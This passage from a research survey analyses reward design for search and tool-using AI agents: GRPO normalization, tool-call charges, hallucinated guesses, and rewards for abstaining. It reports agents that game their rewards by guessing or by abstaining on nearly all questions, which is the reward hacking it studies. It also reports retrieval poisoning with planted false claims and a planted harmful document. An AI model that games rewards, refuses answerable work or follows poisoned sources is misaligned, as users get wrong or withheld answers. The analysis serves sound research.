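Here $m_i$ is the number of charged calls in attempt $i$ and $\bar m$ is the group's average. If the program only subtracted the average, as Peng and colleagues do with their penalty term, the advantages at $\lambda = 0.1$ would be +0.075 and −0.025.

*AdaTIR* calls the consequence sign reversal. A right answer gets a negative advantage, and so becomes less likely, only because it took more calls than its group's average. The paper blames this for unstable training and early collapse. Very small groups make the problem worse. With only two attempts, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in reward (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026), so an extra search counts as heavily against an attempt as a wrong answer would. The size of a penalty for wrong answers can cancel out in the same way, as *EchoSpec*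 (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) proves for groups with no right answers.

Yan comes to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a small charge washes out and has almost no effect. The argument starts from a reward with two parts, one for accuracy and one for thrift, with $\lambda$ as the weight on thrift:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda R_{\text{tool}}$$

A gated charge fits this form if $R_{\text{tool}}$ is minus the number of calls on a right answer and zero on a wrong one. The variance of the reward within a group is

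$$\text{Var}(R) = \sigma_{\text{acc}}^2 + \lambda^2 \sigma_{\text{tool}}^2 + 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(R_{\text{acc}}, R_{\text{tool}})$$

The advantage divides by the square root of this. With a tilde for the difference from the group's average,

$$A_i = \frac{\tilde R_{\text{acc},i} + \lambda \tilde R_{\text{tool},i}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{acc}}^2 + 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(R_{\text{acc}}, R_{\text{tool}}) + \lambda^2 \sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}} \approx \frac{\tilde R_{\text{acc},i}}{\sigma_{\text{acc}}} + O(\lambda)$$

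When $\lambda$ is small, the spread in accuracy dominates the denominator, and the tool-call term's contribution shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$. Yan concludes that, with a single combined reward, a mild penalty does nothing and a heavy one suppresses searches the agent needs.

Both results come from the same formula. The approximation divides by $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$, so it holds only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer is right, $\sigma_{\text{acc}}$ and $\tilde R_{\text{acc}}$ are both zero, $\lambda$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, and the whole signal comes from the charge. Yan had largely removed that case in advance by keeping only training questions that the model got right on some of eight trial attempts and wrong on others.

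Such a filter works best at the start of training, because mixed groups become rarer as the agent improves. If an agent is right half the time, all eight answers in a group are right in about 0.4% of groups. That share rises to 43% at 90% accuracy and 92% at 99%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the model learns nothing from these groups when the reward depends only on correctness, but a charge on calls makes them produce a training signal. That signal may also be erratic, since *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread of rewards produces disproportionately noisy updates on questions where rewards hardly vary.

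This would not encourage guessing if it affected only questions the model can reliably answer from memory. But every answer in a group can also be correct because of a lucky guess.

Suppose searching always works on a question, and seven attempts search once while an eighth answers from memory. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. On average, training therefore favors guessing once memory is right more than half the time, regardless of the size of the charge. But with a gated charge of 0.1, guessing has a higher expected reward only if memory is right more than 90% of the time. The break-even point in training rises as guesses become more common in the group, to about 63% with two guesses out of eight and about 72% with four, but these figures are still well below 90%. Lowering the charge doesn't help much either, since with two guesses, a charge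 of 0.001 raises the break-even point only to 65%.

So normalization can make an agent guess far more often than the penalty alone would justify. The limit on accuracy loss then no longer applies, because training isn't finding the policy with the highest expected reward. This idealized calculation ignores the other parts of GRPO, such as the cap on the size of each update, and assumes that searches nearly always succeed. If a search works 60% of the time, seven searches all succeed in fewer than 3% of groups, and the distortion is slight.

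There is little direct experimental evidence. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed GRPO's normalization in several ways while training a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The four variants finished within four points of one another, so dividing by the standard deviation may not matter much when the reward covers only correctness. A penalty creates reward differences within groups where every answer is correct, and the division can then magnify them. Arora and Zanette penalized long answers, and they dropped the division after accuracy fell sharply with it.

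### One lucky guess

In OTC, Wang and colleagues estimate the fewest calls each question needs. If the model answers a question correctly once without searching, that estimate permanently drops to zero, even if the model guessed.

Guesses succeed often enough for this to matter. A model with a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts without a search. Over many attempts, the minimum number of calls therefore drifts toward the fewest that have ever worked, which may be too few to work reliably. *AdaTIR* describes estimates based on such minimums as biased.

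The damage from a false minimum depends on how often the model's memory is right. Suppose a question takes two searches, which together succeed 60% of the time. With the correct minimum of two, searching has an expected reward of 0.60. After a lucky guess sets a false minimum, OTC multiplies the reward for a right answer with two searches by 0.71, so the expected reward for searching falls to 0.42. If memory is right 5% of the time, the agent should still search, because most guesses would be wrong and score zero. If memory is right 45% of the time, the reward favors guessing, and the agent gives up 15 points of accuracy on that question. A false minimum therefore makes guessing more attractive when the model half-remembers the answer, but gives it no reason to guess about subjects it knows nothing about.

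In one experiment, a reward of this type nearly eliminated searching. When *CARE-PO* reimplemented OTC and trained a 27-billion-parameter model with it, tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. The 9-billion and 4-billion models trained the same way didn't collapse. Lucky guesses could have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, and *CARE-PO* also points to the way GRPO compares attempts. Once every attempt in a group skips its calls, GRPO has no attempt with a search to compare against the others, so the agent can't learn that it should search, though it can still learn to give better answers from memory.

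*CARE-PO* tries to discourage lucky guesses by penalizing missing evidence. Before training, a second model cuts a successful transcript for each task down to its essential steps. The number of steps becomes a fixed budget, and the facts they turn up become a checklist. The penalty for an attempt is the share of the budget it uses, with repeated calls counted twice, plus the share of the checklist it misses. A right answer without any calls finds nothing on the checklist, so its penalty is 1, the same as for a right answer that used the whole budget and found everything.

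With a budget of three calls and the method's default settings, a lucky guess scores 1, the same as a right answer that uses all three calls and finds all the evidence. An agent that finds everything in two calls scores 1.16, but one that needs four calls scores 0.84, which is less than the lucky guess.

An experiment without the penalty for missing evidence gives little sign that the penalty prevented guessing in the 9-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 39.6% without it and 39.8% with it. Correct answers averaged 2.61 calls either way, and only the wrong attempts were longer without the penalty. The rule also gives a model that knows the answer the same full-budget penalty as one that guessed.

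## The case that the answer reward, not the charge, produces guessing

An agent can learn to guess even when tool calls carry no penalty. Under an outcome reward, answering "Houston" to the question about "Curious" scores zero, and so does "I don't know", but the guess had some chance of being right. If this is the main cause of guessing, removing the penalty on calls won't stop it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. They prove that under such binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some possible answer is right, so at least one candidate has a chance above zero of scoring a point, while abstaining always scores zero.

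They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so under binary grading a guess still scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on benchmarks, because developers use benchmark scores to choose between models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

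The argument applies more directly to search agents, because training scores every attempt by exact match, which is a binary grader. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that post-training makes guessing worse by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. A search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since the agent still has to say something when the search fails. After four fruitless searches, the Search-R1 agent guessed "Sam Peckinpah", as its reward encouraged it to do.

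But the proof compares guessing only with abstaining, not with searching. When calls carry no penalty and searches tend to help, an agent that maximizes its reward searches first and guesses only if the search fails. The answer reward therefore explains the "Sam Peckinpah" answer much better than it explains an agent that never searches.

### Agents that stopped abstaining

Several experiments have measured abstention in agents trained without a charge on calls. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ReSearch, an agent other researchers had trained from it with a correctness reward. The prompt told both to answer "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve the question. The Qwen2.5 model abstained on 18.75% of questions and ReSearch on 3.65%, while accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%.

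The test had only 80 questions, so these percentages represent small counts. Abstentions fell from 15 to about 3, while right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong answers from 32 to about 36. Additional right answers therefore offset most of the drop in abstentions. The trained agent had become both better at finding answers and less willing to abstain, and this comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

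In the EchoSpec work, Yang and colleagues repeatedly queried the search engine about each question and hid the passages that gave the answer, until no more turned up. Searching could then no longer find the answer, so the correct response was to abstain. They then trained the same 7B model with the Search-R1 recipe, using a prompt that allowed abstention. Within 100 training steps, abstention on these questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three runs. A 3B model's abstention rate fell from 36.3% to 5.2%.

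This is the best evidence that an answer reward alone can teach an agent to guess. It is weaker evidence that training destroyed the ability to choose when to abstain, because the untrained models weren't good at it. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there. Training mostly removed the models' general willingness to say "I don't know".

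The prompt also makes a large difference. The released Search-R1 agent abstained on 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence when given its own prompt, which doesn't offer abstention, and on 36.6% when given a prompt that allowed it. With that second prompt, though, it also abstained on 30.2% of questions whose evidence was intact. One possible explanation is that Search-R1 rarely abstained during its original training, so the reward had few abstentions to discourage.

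Yang and colleagues also found that agents trained without a tool-call penalty can stop searching too early. They added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the true source in place. Across the base models and released agents they tested, the copies overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers. Search-R1's average fell from 2.49 searches per question to 1.89, because the agent tended to stop once a passage stated an answer. Eight copies of the true claim lowered the average almost as much, to 1.91.

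The false copies worked mainly by crowding the true source out of the search results. When agents retrieved the true source, they switched to the false answer on 25–34% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, compared with 70–85% when they didn't retrieve it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to outcome training on clean data, where the first passage that states an answer is usually good enough. But training seems to explain only a small part of it, because the untrained 7B model followed the false copies only four or five percentage points less often than Search-R1. More searching didn't fully solve the problem either. Search-R1 still switched its answer on 55.5% of questions when the software forced it to search at least three times.

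### How much a wrong answer has to cost

If guessing pays because errors are free, the obvious remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs $w$. An agent whose chance of being right is $p$ should answer only if

$$p - w(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers ($w = 0$), the confidence threshold is zero and the agent should always answer. A penalty of 0.1 raises the threshold to about 9%, a penalty of 1 to 50% and a penalty of 3 to 75%. Developers can get the same threshold by scoring wrong answers at zero and giving $w/(1+w)$ of a point for abstaining.

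A search agent has a third option. Let $p_m$ be the chance that its memory is right, as before, and let $f$ be the chance that one search finds the answer. Assume that the agent is always right when the search succeeds and has only its memory to go on when it fails. Without searching, the best it can do is answer from memory or abstain, whichever is worth more:

$$V = \max\big(0,\; p_m - w(1-p_m)\big)$$

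With a subtracted charge of $\lambda$, searching is worth $f + (1-f)V - \lambda$. This is more than $V$ when

$$f(1-V) > \lambda$$

If errors carry no penalty, $V$ equals $p_m$ and the agent faces the earlier choice between searching and guessing. Raising $w$ lowers $V$ whenever the agent would otherwise have guessed, so penalizing errors makes both searching and abstaining more attractive.

In the table, a search reduces the reward by 0.1. The first number in each pair is the expected reward for guessing, and the second is the expected reward for searching. Abstaining without searching always earns zero.

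| Memory is right | Search finds the answer | Errors free | Best choice | Errors cost 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.95, 0.895 | Guess | 0.90, 0.89 | Guess |
| 85% | 60% | 0.85, 0.84 | Guess | 0.70, 0.78 | Search |
| 20% | 60% | 0.20, 0.58 | Search, then guess if it fails | −0.60, 0.50 | Search, then abstain if it fails |
| 20% | 5% | 0.20, 0.14 | Guess | −0.60, −0.05 | Abstain |

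A gated charge changes the last row, because an agent that searches, finds nothing and abstains loses nothing. Searching first is then worth 0.045 when the error penalty is 1, which is slightly better than abstaining immediately.

The arithmetic assumes that the agent estimates its chance of being right accurately, but models often overestimate it. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 per error, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

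### When abstaining becomes the shortcut

Rewarding abstention can also make an agent abstain too often. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with an extra 0.5 for saying "I don't know" whenever no attempt in the group was right. The agent learned to abstain on hard questions instead of working on them, and its accuracy improved more slowly than with the ordinary reward. In a later test, they replaced their full method with a 0.5 reward for abstaining. The agent abstained on 53.1% of questions, compared with 16.8% under the full method, and got 30.6% right, compared with 44.8%.

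Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is close to the behavior that earns the most reward. An agent that gets half a point for abstaining should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and a small model on hard questions often isn't. With 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for an abstention, the agent that abstained more scores about 57 per 100 questions and the full method about 53. The reward for abstaining was too high for a developer who mainly wants right answers. It also came too early in training, since an agent that stops trying hard questions can't learn to solve them.

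That explanation doesn't fit a more extreme result. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a 7B agent a reward of 0.05 for abstaining. It should have answered whenever its chance of being right was above 5%. Instead, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right, so it earned about 0.05 per question. The same training without a reward for abstaining produced an agent that was right 49.3% of the time.

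GRPO's normalization probably contributed. Take a group of $G$ attempts with no right answers, in which $k$ attempts abstain and the rest are wrong. Yang and colleagues show that for any cost $w$ above zero, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = +\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer cancels out in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, just as the charge on calls does when every answer in a group is right. With one abstention and five wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.24 and each wrong answer gets −0.45, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10. A small reward for abstaining cancels in the same way. An agent that fails often produces many such groups, and each one pushes it strongly toward abstaining.

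Yang and colleagues trained an agent with a 0.1 penalty for errors, so it should have answered whenever it was more than about 9% sure. Within 50 steps of standard GRPO training, it was instead abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions.

### The remedies and what they cost

To fix this, Yang and colleagues subtract the group's average but leave out the division. With an error penalty of 0.1, the abstention in the example above then gets +0.083 and each wrong answer −0.017. Both numbers grow in size as the penalty rises. They also first fine-tune the agent on 3,582 successful search transcripts. In about a quarter of these, the agent had to get past copies of a false claim to reach the true source. During reinforcement learning, the agent gets a full point for abstaining when the evidence is missing, but only 0.25 for a right answer if it never retrieved the source, so a lucky guess gets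 less than a supported answer.

The BAPO method keeps GRPO's division but limits when the 0.5 for abstaining applies:

- It applies only if no attempt in the group is right.
- Early in training it is off, unless abstentions fall below 5%. It comes on fully once accuracy on a validation set has stopped improving for five steps.
- Even then, it stays off for questions on which the attempts give many different answers, since the agent may still be exploring.

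Without the two timing rules, the 3B agent abstained on 35.2% of questions and its accuracy fell from 44.8% to 37.8%. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar group test for models that reason without search, and subtracts a point for abstaining when another attempt in the group is right. Its models still answered 86–91% of questions on average.

Zhang and colleagues set a different reward for abstaining on each question. Their method, AWA-RL, first runs an ordinary agent on the training questions to estimate its chance of success, $p$. The starting reward for abstaining is

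$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

$\gamma$ is the "courage" factor. For a question the agent gets right 30% of the time, abstaining is worth 0.70 when $\gamma = 1$, so the agent should abstain. When $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining is worth only 0.21, so the agent should answer. This change in $\gamma$ lowers the break-even chance of being right from 50% to about 25%. During training, the program lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than the estimates predict and raises it if the agent abstains less often. A separate reward for citing the right passages helps the agent keep learning to search.

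The next table compares each method with an agent trained on answer correctness alone. All use 7B models. The figures are percentages of all questions, and some are calculated from the published accuracy and precision (the share of given answers that are right). The three pairs use different question sets and graders, so only comparisons within a pair are meaningful.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
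|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, correctness only | 51.7 | 0 | 48.3 |
| BAPO | 50.5 | 13.6 | 35.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, correctness only | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, correctness only | 36.5 | 1.9 | 61.6 |
| EchoSpec | 34.9 | 25.9 | 39.2 |

Each method lowered accuracy by one to two and a half points and wrong answers by 12 to 22 points. This is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right one does good. EchoSpec's loss of accuracy looks larger when compared with the released Search-R1, which scored 38.4%. Its drop in wrong answers is also harder to attribute to the reward, since the fine-tuning stage changed how the agent searches.

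The AWA-RL pair is the most useful comparison for working out what causes guessing, because both agents began from the same fine-tuned model and neither was penalized for tool calls. Changing the reward for abstaining cut wrong answers by more than a third.

Fixed rewards for abstaining did worse in the same setting. Accuracy was 48.8% with a reward of 0.2 and 42.6% with 0.8. At 0.8, a well-calibrated agent would answer only when it was more than 80% sure, so more than 80% of its answers should be right, but only 74.7% of the trained agent's answers were. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data without changing the reward. When these made up 30% of the data, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of test questions, while one that began with fine-tuning abstained on 1.8%.

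None of the three methods produces an agent that reliably abstains at the right times. About 77% of the 7B BAPO agent's abstentions were on questions that the ordinary agent also failed in all five tries, so nearly a quarter were on questions that the ordinary agent answered correctly at least once. EchoSpec's 7B agent abstained on 37.6% of questions whose evidence had been deleted, but also on 27.8% of those with the evidence intact.

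AWA-RL's abstentions didn't carry over to Yang and colleagues' test. In one of their two test sets, the released agent never abstained on questions whose evidence had been deleted. In about 60% of attempts it used all four allowed searches and asked for a fifth, and in 27% it gave a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues had allowed up to 20 turns in training, so the low limit may have cut some attempts short, but doubling the limit raised abstention only to about half a percent.

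### How the two causes combine

The answer reward makes guessing better than not answering, and the charge penalizes searching but not guessing. Which matters more depends on the question. The table below takes two cases from the earlier table and gives the best policy under each combination of rewards, again subtracting 0.1 per search.

| Reward | Obscure fact: memory 20%, search 5% | Familiar fact: memory 85%, search 60% |
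|---|---|---|
| No charge, errors free | Search, then guess: 76% wrong | Search, then guess: 6% wrong |
| Charge, errors free | Guess at once: 80% wrong | Guess at once: 15% wrong |
| No charge, errors cost 1 | Search, then abstain: none wrong | Search, then guess: 6% wrong |
| Charge, errors cost 1 | Abstain at once: none wrong | Search, then guess: 6% wrong |

On the obscure fact, removing the charge barely helps, because the search usually fails and the agent guesses anyway. Nearly all the wrong answers there come from scoring errors and abstentions the same. On the familiar fact, the charge accounts for the whole rise in wrong answers from 6% to 15%, because without it the agent would have searched. Penalizing errors also removes that rise, even with the charge in place, because it makes answering with an 85% chance of being right worth less than searching first.

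## How much accuracy a charge costs in like-for-like comparisons

In theory, a small gated charge lowers a fully adapted agent's accuracy by a few points at most. Checking this takes two training runs on the same model and the same questions, one with the charge and one without. Only a handful of papers report such pairs. Some report a loss on every question set tested, and others report no loss.

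### A charge of 0.05 per search

Lin and colleagues used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 8,192 questions each. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per question. Each model had two versions, one trained with an outcome reward and the other with a penalty of 0.05 per search that applied only when the answer was correct.

The table gives exact match (EM) scores in percent. The first three question sets mostly ask for a single fact, and the next four require combining several facts.

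| Question set | Qwen, no charge | Qwen, charge | Llama, no charge | Llama, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 37.8 | 46.1 | 41.2 |
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 59.7 |
| PopQA | 43.9 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA | 36.9 | 29.8 | 38.2 | 31.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37.3 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 33.5 |
| MuSiQue | 16.1 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 11.5 |
| Bamboogle | 29.6 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 36.8 |
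| Average | 38.1 | 33.2 | 40.7 | 36.2 |

The charge lowered accuracy in all 14 comparisons. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about seven points with both models, even though HotpotQA was one of the two sources of training questions, so unfamiliar question types can't fully explain the drop.

Qwen's searches fell from 1.64 per question to 0.77, which is about 18 fewer searches for each right answer lost. At $5 per thousand Google queries, the price Lin and colleagues use, the developer saves nine cents for each extra wrong answer.

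The two runs also differed in prompt and group size. The charged agent's prompt told it to make every search count, while the other prompt allowed unlimited searches, and GRPO compared 15 attempts per question in the charged run instead of five. Decision Shaping, another reward from the same paper, used the charged run's prompt and group size but gave a bonus for searching on questions the untrained model usually failed and for not searching on the rest. With a bonus of 0.1, Qwen scored 36.2%, so the prompt and larger groups probably explain no more than about two of the 4.9 points.

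### Whether the skipped searches were needed

To judge an agent's decisions, Lin and colleagues first work out which questions it could have answered from memory. If the agent didn't search, they check its answer. If it did, they ask again with a prompt that tells it to rely on its own reasoning. They then calculate

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{unsearched and right}}{\text{all unsearched}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{unsearched and right}}{\text{all answerable from memory}}$$

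and combine them into a search-decision score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The Qwen agent trained with a tool-call penalty had a recall of 76.8%, so it skipped most of the searches it didn't need. But its precision was only 36.1%, so nearly two thirds of the answers it gave without searching were wrong. Llama did a little better, with 79.0% recall and 41.4% precision.

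The score doesn't measure whether a search would have helped. The agents trained without a search penalty have the highest accuracy but score close to zero, because they search almost every time. An agent that never searches gets full recall. By the formula, the Qwen model trained without a search engine should average about 36, but the published table lists 23.1, which is just its accuracy.

A wrong guess is avoidable only if a search would have produced the right answer. On MuSiQue, the Qwen agent trained without a charge searched almost every time and still got 84% of questions wrong, so searching would not have corrected most wrong guesses there. Other figures from the same experiments imply that the agent trained with a charge skipped the search on nearly two fifths of the questions its memory couldn't answer, or around 30% of all questions. Its accuracy fell by 4.9 points, so by this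 rough estimate a search would have corrected about one in six of those guesses.

The penalized agent's choices about when to search look worse on a set of questions that no model could answer from memory, where Lin and colleagues expect an agent to search. The Qwen agent trained without a penalty searched on 98.5% of these questions, compared with 43.3% for the one trained with a penalty.

### Training the decision separately

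Lin and colleagues' AdaSearch method does not penalize searches. In its first stage, the model attempts each question ten times from memory and five times with the search engine, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. GRPO compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, so the model never gains by choosing one kind over the other.

The second stage trains the model to choose between memory and search. The program samples several memory-only answers to each training question and labels the question "yes" if at least half are right. The model learns to reason about whether it can answer from memory and to give a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label. In use, the agent gives its verdict first and then answers under the memory prompt or the search prompt.

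AdaSearch cut Qwen's searches by 34%, to 1.08 per question. Average EM fell from 38.1 to 36.0 for Qwen and from 40.7 to 39.0 for Llama. Accuracy on questions answered without searching rose to 45.1% for Qwen and 53.0% for Llama, and the Qwen agent searched on all the unknowable questions. With AdaSearch, Qwen saved about 27 searches per right answer lost, compared with 18 under the charge. When Lin and colleagues planted a harmful document at the top of the first search results, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time against the AdaSearch agent and 91.7% of the time against the uncharged agent.

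An agent can lose accuracy by searching less even when training includes no penalty for searching. Part of the reason is that the labeling rule depends only on how accurate the agent's memory is. If memory is right 60% of the time and searching is right 80% of the time, the question is still labeled "yes" and the agent loses 20 percentage points of accuracy on it. Raising the threshold for a "yes" from 50% to 90% increased Qwen's EM to 36.8, with 1.21 searches per question.

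### The loss against its theoretical limit

If an agent has fully adapted to a search penalty, the most accuracy it can lose is the penalty per search times the number of searches that the agent trained without the penalty used on questions it answered correctly. For Qwen, this limit is about 1.9 points times the average number of searches on those questions. If that average equaled the overall average of 1.64 searches, the limit would be 3.1 points. The measured loss was 4.9 points.

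The loss would fit only if right answers had taken about 2.6 searches each and wrong ones about 1.1. That is hard to believe, since agents tend to search more on questions they find hard. The published averages also weight the question sets differently, but correcting for that would move each figure by only about half a point, too little to close the gap.

If the prompt and group size explain two points of the drop, the remaining three are right at the limit. But counting only the searches saved on right answers lowers the limit to about 1.8 points, under the same assumption about averages, so the agent probably lost more accuracy than the charge can justify.

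Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen with higher charges:

| Charge per search | EM | Searches | Loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 1.64 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 33.2 | 0.77 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 33.0 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 32.1 | 0.67 | 6.0 | 15.6 |

Raising the charge fivefold lowered accuracy by only 1.1 more points. An agent that weighed the charge for each search against its benefit should have reacted much more strongly. GRPO's normalization could explain the weak response, since it cancels out the size of the charge whenever every answer in a group is correct. The agent could also have learned simply to search less, whether or not a search would help.

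The training questions may have encouraged such a habit. Lin and colleagues chose them so that the untrained model could usually answer half of them from memory. On the test questions, the Qwen model trained without search got only 23.1% right. An agent that can't tell which of its memories are correct will guess too often when it moves from the training questions to the test questions, and the limit doesn't cover that case.

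### A flat charge for using any tool

*ProMMSearchAgent* tests the rule from MMSearch-R1, the image-and-text agent, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent sees a picture and a question, and can search for similar images or for text. Its reward is

$$R = 0.9\,c\,(1 - 0.1\,u) + 0.1\,f$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer, $u$ is 1 if the agent used any tool, and $f$ is 1 if it followed the required format. With the format correct, a right answer earns 0.91 with tools and 1 without. The comparison run drops the factor containing $u$ and keeps the same training data and framework.

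The limit here is a tenth of the correct answers that the agent trained without a tool-call penalty reached using tools. All figures are percentages of questions or percentage points.

| Test set | Right, no charge | Right, charge | Loss | Limit | Used tools, no charge | Used tools, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 61.6 | 56.9 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 99.9 | 83.4 |
| InfoSeek | 52.1 | 49.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 100 | 83.2 |
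| SimpleVQA | 58.5 | 54.7 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 99.0 | 63.4 |
| LiveVQA | 32.3 | 29.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 100 | 88.4 |
| MMSearch | 58.5 | 48.2 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 100 | 91.2 |

The accuracy loss exceeds the limit only on MMSearch and equals it on LiveVQA. But the limit is loose because it allows for an agent that stops using tools altogether, and the agents trained with the charge still used tools on most questions. Staying within the limit is therefore only weak evidence that the charge does little harm to accuracy.

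The charge is flat, so calls after the first add nothing to it. A fully adapted agent skips tools only where answering from memory is at least 90% as likely to be right as answering with them, so each skipped question lowers its expected number of right answers by at most 0.1. Its accuracy should therefore fall by no more than a tenth of the share of questions it answers without tools. This limit is 1.7 points on both FVQA-test and InfoSeek, 3.7 on SimpleVQA, 1.2 on LiveVQA and 0.9 on MMSearch. All five measured losses exceed it, though SimpleVQA's does so by only 0.1 points.

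One likely cause is that the agents had better search tools in testing than in training. They trained with text searches of a local copy of Wikipedia and were tested with live Google results. When *ProMMSearchAgent* ran identical queries through both on 246 questions, its main agent got 64.1% right with Google and 56.1% with the local copy. An agent that learned the value of searching with the weaker engine would undervalue searching with the better one.

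Skipped tools, the paper's explanation for the MMSearch loss, can't account for all of it. The charged agent skipped tools on about 15 of the 171 questions. Even if it got all of those wrong and the uncharged agent got them all right, accuracy would have fallen by only 8.8 points. The rest of the drop must come from questions on which the charged agent did use tools.

Some of the accuracy loss may be due to chance. A variant that earned a bonus for every attempt that used a tool used one on every MMSearch question and scored 46.8%, lower than the penalized agent. Small changes to the reward also had effects as large as the penalty's. *ProMMSearchAgent*'s main method labels each training question by whether the untrained model can solve it without tools in any of eight attempts, then rewards the agent for acting on the label. When the weight on that part of the reward rose from 20% to 30%,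 accuracy fell by 2.2 to 4.8 points across the five sets. The penalty lowered all five scores, which is some evidence of a real effect, but single training runs can't establish its size.

With the original weight, that method matched or beat the agent trained without the penalty on four of the five sets while using tools less. On SimpleVQA, it used tools on 74.7% of questions and scored 58.6%.

### One problem in thirty

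*AdaTIR*, which trains agents to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, reports that the OTC reward lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American high school competition, from 23.3% to 20.0%, or 14.2% in relative terms. The set has 30 problems, so the agent got six right instead of seven. The published call counts and productivity figures imply the same change on the 2024 problems.

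*AdaTIR* compares this with its own method, which raised the 2024 score from eight correct answers to ten and left the 2025 score at eight. But the two agents had different uncharged baselines, and the OTC agent could make up to three calls per problem while the AdaTIR agent could make only one. Differences of one or two problems can't show which reward is better.

The method penalizes interpreter use only in right answers, and only on problems that more than a fifth of the group's attempts solve. It computes separate advantages for being correct and for using the interpreter less, then caps the second so that it can't outweigh the first. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a right answer therefore never becomes less likely because it used the interpreter.

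The paper's main results are steadier because they average 16 attempts per problem. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 91.0% to 92.8% as tool calls fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem. Its accuracy rose by 3.3 points on the 2024 AIME and barely changed on the 2025 AIME. On AMC 23, another competition set, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for this model and by 2.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

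In a smaller test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training without the cap on the thrift advantage reduced calls on the 2025 AIME from 0.97 per problem to 0.27, and correct answers from eight to six. With the cap, calls fell to 0.70 and the agent still got eight right. Training without the cap also broke down after about 1,100 steps. The accuracy difference is again only two problems and could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the breakdown.

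### What separates the losses from the rest

In two other experiments, accuracy was higher with a charge. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with search and a code interpreter. Their full method scored 42.5 on HotpotQA, and 39.0 without the charge. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trains models to check scientific claims against figures, using tools that extract a chart's contents. Adding an OTC-style term raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on its two test sets. However, the test prompt encouraged tool use, which may have handicapped the model trained without the term.

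The next table sets these beside the search and mathematics results, including two from Wang and colleagues' tests of OTC.

| Comparison | Calls, no charge | Calls, charge | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
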